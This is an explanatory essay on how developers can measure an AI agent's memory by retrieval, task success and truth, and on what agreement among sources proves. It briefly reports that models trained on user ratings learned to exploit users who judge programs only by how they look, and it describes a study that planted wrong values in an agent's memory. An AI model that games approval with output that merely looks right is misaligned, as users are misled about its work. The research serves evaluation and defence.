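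The self-search group did best on new claims but rated its second session only 3.5 out of 5, while every other session averaged between 4.7 and 4.9. The low rating came from only 63 people and concerned a test of unfamiliar claims, so it may reflect an unpleasant quiz more than an unpleasant way of learning. Still, a developer who chose among the four designs by user ratings would have ranked self-search last.

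Whether any of this counts against Althea depends on its purpose. A platform that wants people to recognise a false rumour today has good reason to use the summary version, which raised accuracy from 59% to 84%. Someone who always has the assistant available may not need to check claims without it, just as most people no longer need to do long division. But a school wants students to be able to check claims on their own, so the first-session score is the wrong metric for it. Few assistants seem to serve that objective well. Churina and colleagues report that Sturgeon and others scored assistants on six ways of supporting people's agency, and that encouraging learning was among the lowest-scoring. The best model got less than half the available marks, and more capable models did no better than others.

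### Where users can judge the result

Approval still has some value despite these results. People know whether a recipe worked, whether the instructions fixed their printer, and whether a letter sounds like them. For matters of taste, such as the tone of a letter, their approval is nearly the objective itself. OpenAI still describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is weaker evidence, because people can give one to a flattering answer as well as a helpful one.

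Knowing the subject also helps people judge answers. Venkit and colleagues asked each participant, most of them researchers or doctoral students, to bring technical questions from their own field, so they could recognise poor answers that a newcomer might have accepted. Even the hurried judges in the experiments by Wen and colleagues did better than chance before the training. A company choosing between two finished versions of an assistant can therefore learn something from users' preferences, if it has not already trained either version to win them.

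The METR trial shows that the same person can judge one result well and another badly. The programmers could tell whether their code worked, and reviewers with high standards checked it, so the programmers' approval would have been good evidence that it did. They could not observe how long the task would have taken without AI, and their estimate of AI's effect on completion time was off by 39 percentage points.

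Ratings also depend on when users give them. A user who rates a program right after reading it can judge only whether it looks right, which Wen and colleagues' models learned to exploit. After running the program for a week, the user would know about any crashes. A developer could ask for the rating then, but fewer users would reply and the feedback would arrive later.

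## Measuring a knowledge store by use, task success and truth

Developers can check whether an agent retrieves a given item from its knowledge store, whether the item improves task outcomes, and whether it is true. They can find retrievals in the system's own logs. To measure the item's effect on tasks, they need a record of outcomes and an estimate of what those outcomes would have been without it. To check whether the item is true, they need evidence from outside the store.

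A "yes" to one question doesn't imply a "yes" to the others. Suppose a company's software agent keeps these notes:

| Note | Does the agent retrieve it? | Would it help? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Log in at the old address" (the company has closed it) | Often | No | No |
| "Uploads over 10 MB fail" (the real limit is 12 MB), filed under a forgotten project name | Never | Yes | No |
| "The company was founded in 1987" | Never | No | Yes |

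The second note is false, but an agent that found and followed it would compress its files to under 10 MB, and its uploads would go through.

Retrieving a record is also different from benefiting from it in working memory systems. *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Waseem, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) compared three of these systems on 40 six-step shopping tasks, in which later steps could depend on products chosen earlier. At each step the system could supply up to three stored records.

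| Memory system | Records retrieved per task | Share of records marked as used | Rise in share of steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acontext | 14.7 | 15% | 2.3 points |
| Hindsight | 14.5 | 71% | 7.4 points |
| Mem0 | 11.4 | 84% | 7.9 points |

Acontext helped the least, although it retrieved the most. It returned two built-in records at the first step, before it had stored anything about the task. The figures for use are rough because the researchers estimated use from overlapping words when a model didn't report it.

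### Memory Worth

Memory Worth is aimed at the second question. It is the score that Simsek builds from each memory's two counters, S for successful tasks and F for failures:

MW = S / (S + F).

The memories retrieved for one task share a single point of credit. The system can split the point equally, so that each of eight memories gets an eighth, or give more to those that match the query better. A memory that the agent has never retrieved scores 0.5. Keeping both counters distinguishes 8 successes out of 10 from 80 out of 100, which is much stronger evidence even though both give a score of 0.8.

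Simsek proves that the score converges to the probability of success on tasks for which the agent retrieves the memory. The proof assumes that this probability stays constant whatever has happened before, and that the agent's chance of retrieving the memory and the memory's share of the credit never fall below some minimum. Simsek also assumes that, given the history so far, retrieval is independent of success, but the proof doesn't need this. If it were true, success would be equally likely with and without each memory, so all memories' scores would converge to the same value, making them useless. The score reflects usefulness only if the agent doesn't retrieve some memories mainly for tasks that are hard or easy for other reasons.

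Simsek's first simulation meets that condition by retrieving at random. The store holds 100 memories, each with a true usefulness between 0 and 1. Every task draws eight of them, and its chance of success is their average usefulness plus some noise. The rank correlation between Memory Worth and true usefulness rose from 0.66 after 2,000 tasks to 0.89 after 10,000. (A rank correlation compares two orderings, and runs from −1 if they are reversed to 1 if they are identical.) Learning is slow because each memory supplies only an eighth of the average, so in the long run a perfect memory scores about 0.56 and a worthless one about 0.44.

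The score cannot separate useful memories from useless ones if they are always retrieved together. In another simulation, the agent always retrieved a memory with a usefulness of 0.90 alongside one with a usefulness of 0.05, and both scores settled at about 0.49. When the good memory appeared without the other in 10% of tasks, the scores were 0.496 and 0.490. Simsek saw a meaningful difference only at around 30%, a threshold that depends on the details of the simulation. The problem also arose with real sentences and an ordinary search by meaning. A note on reversing a list in Python and a note on Python lists in general both ended at 0.77, although only the first helped with the task.

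When the good memory never appeared with its companion, it scored 0.546. Simsek suggests that more tasks would raise this score to 0.90. But according to the theorem, it should stay near 0.55, because about 55% of tasks with the memory succeed. Memory Worth can rank memories, but it doesn't estimate how much a memory contributes.

In a simulation where the agent preferred memories with high scores, the rank correlation still reached about 0.90. Early luck could in principle keep a poor memory in use, but the correlation stayed high because a poor memory that the agent retrieves often also collects failures quickly. The usefulness of the memories never changed in the simulation, so it doesn't establish how the loop would behave if usefulness changed over time.

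### When an item is used for hard tasks

Real agents look up specialist knowledge when a task seems to need it, rather than at random, and such tasks are often hard. Specialist knowledge can therefore have a low task success rate, just as a surgeon who takes the most difficult cases can have a high death rate.

To simulate this, Simsek added 30 specialist memories, each with a usefulness of 0.85, that the agent retrieved only for hard tasks. The base success rate was 28% for hard tasks and 78% for easy ones. The rank correlation between Memory Worth and usefulness fell to about −0.33, so the score tended to rank better memories below worse ones. Comparing the memories on hard tasks alone raised the correlation to about +0.14, still far below 0.89.

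An example shows how the reversal happens. Suppose an item raises the success rate from 30% to 40% on hard tasks and from 90% to 95% on easy ones, but the agent uses it in 80 of 100 hard tasks and only 20 of 100 easy ones.

| | Hard tasks | Easy tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the item | 32 of 80 (40%) | 19 of 20 (95%) | 51 of 100 (51%) |
| Without the item | 6 of 20 (30%) | 72 of 80 (90%) | 78 of 100 (78%) |

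The item helps with both kinds of task, yet overall, tasks without it succeed 27 percentage points more often, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. Its Memory Worth is 0.51, below the overall success rate of 0.645, so a system that deleted below-average memories would delete it.

A developer who can label tasks as hard or easy can compare, within each group, the success rates with and without the stored item. But labels may not exist, or they may be too coarse, because the agent may use the item mostly for the hardest of the hard tasks.

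Replaying the tasks avoids the need for labels. The developer reruns the 100 tasks in which the agent used the item, this time without it. The 80 hard tasks produce 24 successes and the 20 easy ones produce 18, for a total of 42 instead of 51. The item adds 9 successes per 100 tasks, and the mix of hard and easy tasks can't distort the comparison because it is the same in both runs. Replaying all 200 tasks with and without the item would give a smaller benefit, 7.5 per 100, because the agent uses the item mostly where it helps more.

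### Replaying single decisions

In *MemCredit*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made such comparisons for single decisions. They used ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, because it can be restored exactly to an earlier state. From each saved state, they ran the same model once with a given memory in its prompt and once without it, then compared the rewards.

Of 1,041 such comparisons, 86.9% showed no measurable difference. Memories helped more after a failure, with an average benefit of 0.176, compared with 0.029 otherwise. How closely a memory matched the current situation had almost no correlation with its benefit (−0.011). The direction of the correlation was also unstable, at −0.191 in one part of the data and +0.135 in another.

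Replaying every decision would be far too slow in use, so a small trained program predicts each memory's benefit instead. Its predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.22 with the measured benefits. Even so, when the prompt had room for 500 tokens of memory, choosing memories by predicted benefit led to 86.6% of tasks being completed, compared with 65.7% for keyword search. With room for 750 tokens, the advantage shrank from 21 points to 9. A weak measure of usefulness thus worked much better than a measure of relevance, especially when space was short.

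Testing memories by removing one at a time can undervalue duplicates. If two notes both contain the code for a door, removing either changes nothing, so each looks worthless. A system that deleted both on this evidence would lose the code. Guo and colleagues reduce the problem by testing each memory alongside different selections of the others, from none to a nearly full prompt. Their method can still miss memories that help only in combination.

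Systems that rewrite their memory also need to compare each new version with the previous one. Suppose a memory supports 70 correct answers before a rewrite and 72 after it. The rewrite added 2 correct answers, but rewarding it for the final score credits it with all 72. *Learning What to Remember* (2026) tested this on extracting information from documents. Only the method that credited each rewrite with its own contribution did consistently better than having no persistent memory.

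Replay also works only for tasks that can be repeated. A developer can reset a simulated kitchen, but an agent can't unsend an email to find out what would have happened otherwise. For such tasks, the nearest substitute is to randomly withhold an item from some future tasks and compare the results with those of tasks where it was available.

### The observability inversion

The operators of a search engine rarely find out whether a searcher went on to finish a report or book a trip, so they measure the relevance of the results instead. Ai (2026), in *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval*, argues that the situation reverses when an agent does the searching. Developers can record what the agent retrieved, whether it entered the prompt, whether the agent's next action changed, and whether the task succeeded. Because the agent is a program, they can also run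 the task again with a different memory. Ai calls this change the observability inversion, in which an item's effect becomes easier to measure and its relevance to the topic becomes less informative on its own.

Ai adds two qualifications. Task success depends on both the quality of the memory and the competence of the agent, since a strong model can compensate for a bad memory, and a weak model may not make use of a good memory. In results from Waseem and colleagues, for example, Mem0 raised the share of steps completed from 18% to 34% with GPT-5.5 and from 31% to 38% with Claude Opus 4.8, but the share stayed at 23% with Gemini 3.5 Flash. A developer who tested Mem0 with only one of these models could have concluded that it was excellent or useless, depending on the model.

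Success or failure alone also doesn't reveal the cause. The agent may never have stored the right item, or it may have deleted it, failed to retrieve it, or ignored it. In the shopping tasks, no more than 1.4% of runs under any memory system completed all six steps, so the final result would barely have separated the systems. Automatic labels suggested that the systems had quite different problems. For Acontext, 327 of 360 failures were labeled as misuse of retrieved records, whereas the most common label for Mem0 was inconsistency between steps. Nobody checked these labels by hand, but they suggest where a developer should look first.

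Ai therefore recommends measuring four things together: the contents of the store, whether the agent retrieves and acts on the right item, whether the task succeeds with a named model, and the total cost. The older measures remain useful for diagnosis. The inversion is only partial, because an agent's log may show that it booked a hotel but not whether the guest slept well.

### Items that stop being true

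An item that was accurate when the agent stored it can be false by the time the agent uses it. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that saves a travel plan and then leaves its team. While it is away, the others replace the hotel. When it returns, the old booking is still relevant, matches its source and is easy to retrieve, but the agent should not act on it.

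Memory Worth can detect some of these cases. In Simsek's test with real sentences, facts about Czechoslovakia scored about 0.97 while the tasks were written as if the country still existed. After the tasks switched to questions about its break-up, the score fell to 0.17 by the end of the test. However, the score took a few hundred tasks to fall to 0.4, and it fell only because the tasks depended on those facts.

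TRACE instead looks for later events that replace an item or remove something it depends on. If the team changes its destination, for example, a saved train recommendation is out of date even if nobody mentions the train. In one test, an agent returned to a team after four teammates had changed the shared information. With Qwen3.5, TRACE kept 96.0% of the information that was still valid and rejected 98.8% of what was not. An agent that returned with an empty memory kept none of the valid information. Yet the empty memory had higher overall accuracy, 96.4% against 94.3%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have discarded the store. The model could presumably answer most questions without the stored information.

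TRACE had no consistent advantage over simpler methods on a set of tasks where updates explicitly replaced old items. When the changes were implicit, it did much better than most of them but used about 2.3 times as many tokens.

### Resemblance to a trusted source

Task success is a poor test for a store of general facts, such as an encyclopedia, because most facts aren't tied to a task. Checking how closely the text resembles a source that people already trust is easier but can mislead, as *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) shows. The paper presents an encyclopedia of the same name, which language models wrote from what they had learned in training, without looking anything up. It compares this encyclopedia with Grokipedia, whose maker, Elon Musk's company xAI, has not published its method.

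The researchers took the 1,000 most-edited English Wikipedia articles that also had a Grokipedia version. A language model extracted up to ten claims from each article and judged whether the Wikipedia page on the subject supported each claim, contradicted it or did neither. They measured the similarity of the two texts by comparing how often words appear in each, giving more weight to rare words.

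| | LLMpedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to Wikipedia's wording (0 to 1) | 0.256 | 0.493 |
| Claims supported | 86.0% | 79.1% |
| Claims contradicted | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| Neither | 13.3% | 19.1% |

Grokipedia was nearly twice as close to Wikipedia's wording but had more than twice the rate of false claims. When the claims were checked against other selected websites, the false rates were close, at 0.7% and 1.7%. A sentence can copy nearly every word of its source but get the date wrong, and a correct paraphrase may share few words with the original.

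A comparison of two encyclopedias can't show that similarity and truth are unrelated in general, and an exact copy of Wikipedia would have passed the first check perfectly. Grokipedia's articles also averaged 7,376 words and LLMpedia's 2,016, so the claims may not have been equally difficult. The false rates are the least certain figures in the table. A person reviewed 99 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with at most 24 of the 33 that marked a claim as contradicted. If the judge was equally harsh on both encyclopedias, their order would stay the same.

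Because many claims fall into the "neither" category, the articles can also be judged by either the share of claims supported or the share contradicted. Saeed and Razniewski built most of LLMpedia by starting from one article and following its links. One link away from the start, Wikipedia supported 94% of the claims it could be used to check. Six links away it supported 56%, but the share it contradicted stayed at or below 2% throughout. Saeed and Razniewski favor the view that the articles hardly got worse, and they attribute the drop in support to thinner coverage in Wikipedia. But some of the unverified claims could also be false, and we can't tell how many from these figures.

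### Corrections from users

A user who knows the subject can sometimes supply the missing evidence. *Iterate Until Retrieved* (Hazoom, Patel and colleagues, 2026) studied two assistants that companies use for product support. In a sample of 5,000 pieces of feedback, 42.3% of the comments on the chat assistant and 21.5% of those on the support-ticket assistant stated a fact that could help later users. For example, one user noted that only a workspace owner can reset a colleague's password in a certain version of the software. Much of the remaining feedback was vague or concerned matters such as tone.

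Storing a correction does not guarantee that a chat assistant will use it. Hazoom and colleagues turned 100 corrections into short entries and tested them on 110 real questions about the same subjects. The assistant retrieved the relevant entry for 52% of the questions and cited it for 41%. They then developed a method that tests each entry on several sample questions and rewrites it until the assistant retrieves it. This raised the figures to 77% and 68%. On a larger set that included artificial questions, the method raised the share of answers that took account of the correction from 52% to 73%.

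In a live test, the researchers hid the corrections from a random fifth of users for five days. The rate of thumbs-up clicks in that group fell by 11.44% relative to the trend among other users. The p-value was 0.055, so if the corrections had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in 18. The result is fair evidence that users preferred the corrected answers.

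None of these tests checks whether the user's correction was right. The rewriting method optimises how easily the assistant finds an entry, so it would make a mistaken correction as easy to find as a correct one. By default, an administrator has to approve each entry before publication, but companies can turn this step off. Users also correct only the errors they notice.

A true correction can also do harm if the system applies it too widely. Ai gives the example of a traveller who rejects an itinerary. The lesson might apply to that trip, to that traveller, or to everybody. Ai proposes using the narrowest scope that explains the correction and widening it only after repeated, independent evidence. This conjecture still needs testing.

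Finally, the store must be able to make corrections. *HEAMS*, a set of benchmarks by Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026), includes tests of whether a memory system can correct or delete an item when its user asks. They found that systems that performed well on tasks could do poorly on user control, the category that includes these tests.

### Errors that an agent learns from itself

Errors matter more in a knowledge store than in a single answer because the agent may later use its own output as evidence. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes how an agent retrieves a flawed record of an earlier task as an example to follow, makes a similar mistake, and stores the new attempt as another example.

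*MemDoctor* (2026) planted wrong values in an agent's memory and followed them through long conversations. The planted values raised the rate of wrong answers by 43 percentage points, and 80% of them were still in memory at the end. The agent cited the planted record in 97% of its wrong answers, so a citation to memory did not show that the answer was correct. The planted values raised the failure rate by 68 points when nothing else in the store could answer the question, but by only 10 points when other records or images still supported the right answer.

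An error can also stay in memory for a while without affecting the answers, according to *When Errors Become Memories* (2026). In its experiments, errors usually persisted more through updates to the memory than through the conversation. Correcting the memory therefore worked better than correcting the conversation alone, and correcting both removed nearly all of the remaining effect.

Deleting the faulty item may not be enough if the agent has already learned from it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a cycle they call error reproduction. An agent infers a bad rule and follows it, leaving a record of its actions. It later infers the same bad rule from that record, which remains even if the original rule is deleted. Under Memory Worth, the new copy would also start with empty counters and a neutral score of 0.5, because the earlier failures were counted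 against the deleted item.

Their alternative keeps the records of past tasks but not the rules. For each new task, the agent works out advice from the records if that seems worthwhile, uses it once and discards it. They compared this with a version that stored the advice for later.

| Model and tasks | Success when advice is discarded | Success when advice is kept |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, household chores | 54.7% | 26.7% |
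| Llama 4 Scout, shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household chores | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Discarding the advice helped in all four cases, though by only 3 points in one of them. The experiment doesn't show that reproducing errors caused the difference, because stored rules could also do harm by being too general for the next task. Discarding the advice doesn't fully break the cycle, because the records still contain actions the agent took on bad advice.

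The cycle also makes it misleading to count how many items in a store support a claim. If an agent infers a rule, acts on it ten times and draws the same lesson from each record, the store will hold eleven entries that agree. All eleven come from a single inference, so the ten later entries add almost no evidence that the rule is true.

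## How agreement between independent sources supports a claim

Agreement among eleven people who had each checked the rule for themselves would be very strong evidence, unlike agreement among the agent's eleven entries. Corroboration is support for a claim from additional sources that reached it by a different route. A system can use corroboration without an answer key, because it can observe whether its sources agree without knowing whether they are right. The strength of this evidence depends on how reliable and how independent the sources are. Sources are independent if, given whether the claim is true, an error by one doesn't make an error by another more likely.

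### The gain from each source

Bayes' rule gives the size of the gain. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 80% means odds of 4. When a source reports that the claim is true,

new odds = old odds × P(report | claim true) / P(report | claim false).

Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, so its odds are 1, and a source answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, whichever answer is correct. The source confirms a true claim with probability 0.8 and a false one with probability 0.2, so its "yes" multiplies the odds by 4 and raises the probability to 80%. A "yes" from a second, equally accurate and independent source raises the odds to 16, a probability of 94%, and a third raises them to 64, a probability of 98.5%. If the third source had said "no", the odds would have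 been divided by 4 instead, and the probability would have returned to 80%.

If two of the three sources copied the third, the probability stays at 80%. A copy repeats the original whether the claim is true or false, so it multiplies the odds by 1.

The claim's initial probability also matters. If it were 1%, three independent confirmations would raise it to only 39%. Confirmation is also weak evidence when the source often confirms false claims. If a source confirms 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones, its confirmation multiplies the odds that a claim is true by only 1.5.

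When many sources agree, even a small chance of copying greatly weakens the support their agreement gives a claim. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all the sources copied a single one, which is right 80% of the time, and that otherwise they are independent. The table shows the probability that the claim is true when all of them confirm it.

| Sources, all confirming | Certainly independent | 10% chance of copying |
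|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 95.2% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 89.8% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 81.9% |

When sources may have copied from one another, ten that all agree support a claim less than three that all agree. If independent sources are each right 80% of the time, ten of them will all be right only 11% of the time, and twenty about 1%, so perfect agreement is a sign of copying. This assumes that the sources' accuracy is known. If they might be more than 80% accurate, perfect agreement could also be a sign of accuracy.

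### Agreement on one of many answers

Agreement is stronger evidence when there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose a question has eleven possible answers, each equally likely at the start to be the correct one, and a source that errs is equally likely to give any of the ten false answers. If the source is right 80% of the time, the probability that it gives a particular false answer is 0.2/10, or 0.02. Its report therefore multiplies the odds of the answer it gives by 0.8/0.02, or 40.

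One report raises the odds from 1/10 to 4, which is again 80%. The second raises them to 160, or 99.4%, compared with 94% for two sources on a yes-or-no question. The figure is higher because two sources will rarely make the same mistake when ten are possible, but can easily do so when there is only one.

Real errors are spread less evenly. If half of all errors fall on one popular wrong answer, a report of that answer multiplies the odds that it is correct by only 8, and two such reports leave its probability at 86%. In *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2015) describe a search for the height of Mount Everest in which the most frequent figure was 29,035 feet. They take Wikipedia's figure of 29,029 to be correct. Several websites would be unlikely to arrive at the same wrong number out of thousands by chance, so they probably took it from a common source.

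### Condorcet's jury theorem

When sources disagree, the simplest response is to go with the majority. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when this is a good idea. His theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of them correct. It assumes that each voter has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. The probability that the majority is right then increases with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

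If five independent voters are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time. This is the sum of the probabilities that exactly three, four or five of them are right (30.9%, 36.0% and 16.8%). If each voter were right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right 32% of the time, so majority voting lowers accuracy when each voter is wrong more often than right.

The 84% is an average over close and lopsided votes. By Bayes' rule, with even starting odds, a 3–2 majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single voter, and a unanimous vote is right 98.6% of the time. A system that stores only the winning answer loses the vote margin.

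Independence is hard to achieve even when nobody copies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, by Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021), points out that a secret ballot stops voters from influencing each other but does not remove the causes that affect them all. Jurors hear the same witnesses, think in the same concepts and sit in the same hot room. If one of them is wrong, the evidence is more likely to have been misleading, so the others are more likely to be wrong too.

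Suppose the evidence is sound in five cases out of six and misleading in the sixth. Each voter is right 80% of the time when the evidence is sound and 20% of the time when it is misleading. Every voter is still right 70% of the time overall, but a majority of five is right 79% of the time, instead of the 84% it would be if their errors were independent. Adding voters can't raise this above 83%, because a large group almost always gets the misleading cases wrong.

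Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a tension between two assumptions of Condorcet's jury theorem: that voters judge independently, and that each is more likely to be right than wrong. Voters who share evidence are independent only once that evidence is held fixed, but for some evidence they are more likely to be wrong than right. Dietrich and Spiekermann reject the conclusion that huge groups are infallible, but defend the more modest claim that larger groups tend to be more reliable.

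### Witnesses who agree

Philosophers have asked whether agreement between sources could support a belief even if nobody knew that the sources were reliable. In *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946), C. I. Lewis considered "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story". One such report may do little to confirm the story. But a false witness could tell any of a vast number of stories, so several independent false witnesses are unlikely to tell the same one. Lewis compared this to drawing the only white marble from a very large number of marbles several times in a row.

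The earlier calculation supports him. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely false stories and each witness tells the true story 10% of the time. Each report of the same story then multiplies the odds that it is true by about 111. The probability that the story is true is 10% after one report, 92.5% after two, and 99.9% after three.

Lewis wanted to apply this to memory. A single childhood recollection may be doubtful, but many that fit together could make each other highly probable. He added that each report must have some credibility of its own. The witnesses in the example easily meet this condition, since someone purely guessing would get the true story only about once in a thousand attempts.

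Laurence BonJour disagreed in 1985, arguing that if the witnesses are independent, enough agreement will leave truth-telling as the only explanation, so that "no antecedent degree of warrant or credibility is required". This mattered to him because he was defending coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together and don't need a foundation.

Bayes' rule supports Lewis, because a report with no credibility multiplies the odds by 1, leaving them unchanged, and so does any number of independent reports like it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* credits the first argument of this sort to Michael Huemer in 1997 and a more general proof to Erik Olsson in 2002. A review of Olsson's book *Against Coherence* (2005) in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews identifies this as a problem for BonJour's attempt to justify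 beliefs about the external world. Independence matters just as much. In *The Impossibility of Coherence* (2005), Olsson notes that coherence has no effect on the likelihood of truth if the witnesses have "fudged their story into agreement".

Lewis's more ambitious claim, that agreement can make a statement probable enough to rely on, is less secure. Olsson and Shogenji (2004) examine it for memory in *Can we trust our memories?* and conclude that the strong connection he needed depends on the Principle of Indifference, the rule that possibilities count as equally probable when nothing favours one over another. People who reject that rule can still accept that agreement makes a statement more probable, but they need not accept that it becomes probable enough to rely on.

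Huemer later withdrew his own objection to coherentism. He explains in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* (2011) that the objection needed conditional independence as an extra assumption. He prefers different definitions of both independence and lack of credibility. On his definition, a report lacks credibility if it does not raise the claim's probability when the second witness fails to confirm it. Agreement can then raise the probability, but a single report also raises it slightly before anyone has heard the second witness, because that witness might agree. Lewis would have counted that increase as some initial credibility.

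William Roche reads BonJour as requiring only that each report leave its claim 50% probable. With ten false alternatives, such a report has raised the claim's probability from 9%, so it is strong evidence on its own. Ted Poston, in *Coherence & Confirmation* (2021), questions how much the formal results show about justification. He argues that the verdict against BonJour comes from the probabilistic framework and need not apply to Paul Thagard's theory, in which beliefs cohere by explaining one another. A developer who wants to know how probable a stored claim is can't use Poston's argument to set the formal results aside, because the developer's question is about probability.

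### The impossibility results

Two theorems show that even when sources are independent and each has some credibility, a more coherent set of reports is not always more likely to be true, other things being equal. This holds for any measure of coherence that depends only on the probabilities of what the reports say. A system therefore cannot rely on such a measure to rank sets of claims by how likely they are to be true.

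*An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2006) compares two sets of three claims, starting with their probabilities before any reports come in.

| Number of false claims in the set | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| One | 30% | 20% |
| Two | 10% | 70% |
| Three | 55% | 5% |

A separate source then confirms each claim. If each confirmation multiplies the odds of its claim by 10, the probability that all three claims are true is 61% for set A and 65% for set B. If each confirmation only doubles the odds, the probability is 17% for A and 15% for B. B has the higher probability with the stronger sources because they rarely confirm two false claims. The main risk is then that exactly one claim is false, which was more likely in A before the confirmations. Weaker sources may well confirm two false claims, which is the main risk in B.

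Coherence is supposed to depend on the claims, not on who reports them. The guarantee fails for good sources if A is more coherent and for poor sources if B is. This conflict does not arise under the measures Bovens and Hartmann considered when each set has only two claims and the two sets, each taken as a whole, have equal starting probabilities.

Olsson's theorem covers the simplest case, two witnesses who say exactly the same thing. Each witness is either completely reliable or a guesser who asserts the claim with a probability equal to its prior probability, h. If r is the initial chance that a witness is reliable, the probability of the claim after both have asserted it is

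(h + r(1 − h))² / (h + r²(1 − h)).

| Initial chance that each witness is reliable | Claim that started at 10% | Claim that started at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 37% |
| 50% | 93% | 89% |

In the second row, the claim that was initially less likely ends up more probable. Two guessers would rarely both assert an unlikely claim, so when two witnesses do, they are probably reliable. In the first row, reliable witnesses are so rare that this effect can't make up for the claim's lower initial probability.

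Some measures of coherence give agreement on an unlikely claim a higher score because it is more striking. The first row contradicts these measures, and the second contradicts any measure that gives such agreement a lower score. A measure that gives every case of full agreement the same score avoids both contradictions, but it can't explain why one agreed claim is more probable than another. Olsson observes that a measure could similarly avoid the problem in Bovens and Hartmann's example by counting sets A and B as equally coherent.

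Bovens and Hartmann think the weakest assumption is that any two sets can be ranked, so they leave some pairs unranked. *On the alleged impossibility of coherence* (Meijs and Douven, 2007) sets out other ways for coherentists to resist both results. Several philosophers dispute what "other things being equal" should include. According to the Stanford entry, higher coherence usually went with higher probability in Staffan Angere's computer simulations, for almost every established measure.

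Angere's result supports coherence as a rule of thumb. The rule is less reliable for a system that searches for the most coherent set of claims, because such a search can find sets that are coherent but false. Olsson (2002) notes in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* that a good novel is coherent, perhaps far more so than reality. To judge a set of claims, a system also needs evidence about where the claims came from and how reliable those sources are.

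### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Agreement can supply some of that evidence about reliability. In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2014), Platanios, Blum and Mitchell show how to estimate the error rates of several judges without knowing a single correct answer. Two judges of a yes-or-no question agree when both are right or both are wrong. If they err with probabilities e₁ and e₂, and both err together with probability e₁₂, their agreement rate is

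a = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂.

If two judges with error rates e₁ and e₂ err independently, the rate at which both err, e₁₂, is e₁e₂, so they agree at a rate of 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁e₂. Two judges who each err 10% of the time therefore agree 82% of the time. But with only two judges, the agreement rate doesn't determine their error rates, since a perfect judge and one who errs 18% of the time would also agree 82% of the time.

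A third judge solves the problem by providing three agreement rates for three unknown error rates. With independent errors, the equation for each pair can be rewritten as

2a₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂).

Multiplying the equations for the two pairs that include judge 1, and dividing by the equation for the remaining pair, gives

(1 − 2e₁)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1).

Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree 86% of the time, 1 and 3 agree 77%, and 2 and 3 agree 74%. If e₁ is judge 1's error rate, then (1 − 2e₁)² is 0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48, or 0.81, so 1 − 2e₁ is 0.9 and judge 1 errs 5% of the time. The same method gives error rates of 10% for judge 2 and 20% for judge 3. If all three pairs instead agree 82% of the time, each judge errs 10% of the time.

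There is a second solution in which every judge errs 90% of the time, because three judges who reversed all their answers would agree just as often. Ruling it out requires assuming that the judges do better than chance, just as Lewis's witnesses need some initial credibility.

The estimate also depends heavily on the judges' errors being independent. The table shows how the formula's estimate changes as three judges, each with a true error rate of 10%, share more of their errors.

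| How often any two err together | Agreement rate | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 82% | 10% |
| 5% | 90% | 5.3% |
| 10% (always together) | 100% | 0% |

Judges who always make the same mistakes agree with each other just as fully as judges who are always right, so no analysis of agreement alone can detect the mistakes.

Platanios and colleagues tested their methods on NELL, a program that learned from the web to sort noun phrases into categories such as "river" and "bird". It used several classifiers based on different clues, such as a phrase's spelling or the verbs that appear with it. The researchers had about 20,000 labelled examples for each of 15 categories and used them only to check the methods' estimates.

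Assuming that three of the classifiers erred independently produced estimated error rates that were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points, a large error for categories such as "bird", where the true rates were all below 10%. Some estimates were impossible because they fell below 0% or above 50%. NELL's developers had worked hard to make the classifiers' errors independent, but two classifiers erred together roughly nine times as often as independence would predict.

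The researchers then dropped the assumption. Many combinations of individual and joint error rates can produce the same agreement rates, so they chose the combination in which the errors were as close to independent as possible. With four classifiers, the estimates were off by 0.5 points on average and ranked the classifiers correctly in all 15 categories. The method did less well on brain scans of people reading a story, where each classifier had to decide which of two passages a scan belonged to. Those estimates were off by 4.4 points with eight classifiers and 11 points with four.

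This improved method still can't detect judges who always err together. They agree completely, as independent judges who never erred would, so the method would estimate an error rate of zero and no dependence.

Logical constraints can reveal some shared errors. In a second paper with the same main title, Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) add such constraints, for example that some categories are mutually exclusive. If every classifier labels a phrase as both a city and a bird, they agree completely, but at least one label must be wrong. Finding a shared mistake that breaks no rule requires a correct answer from another source.

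### What corroboration leaves untested

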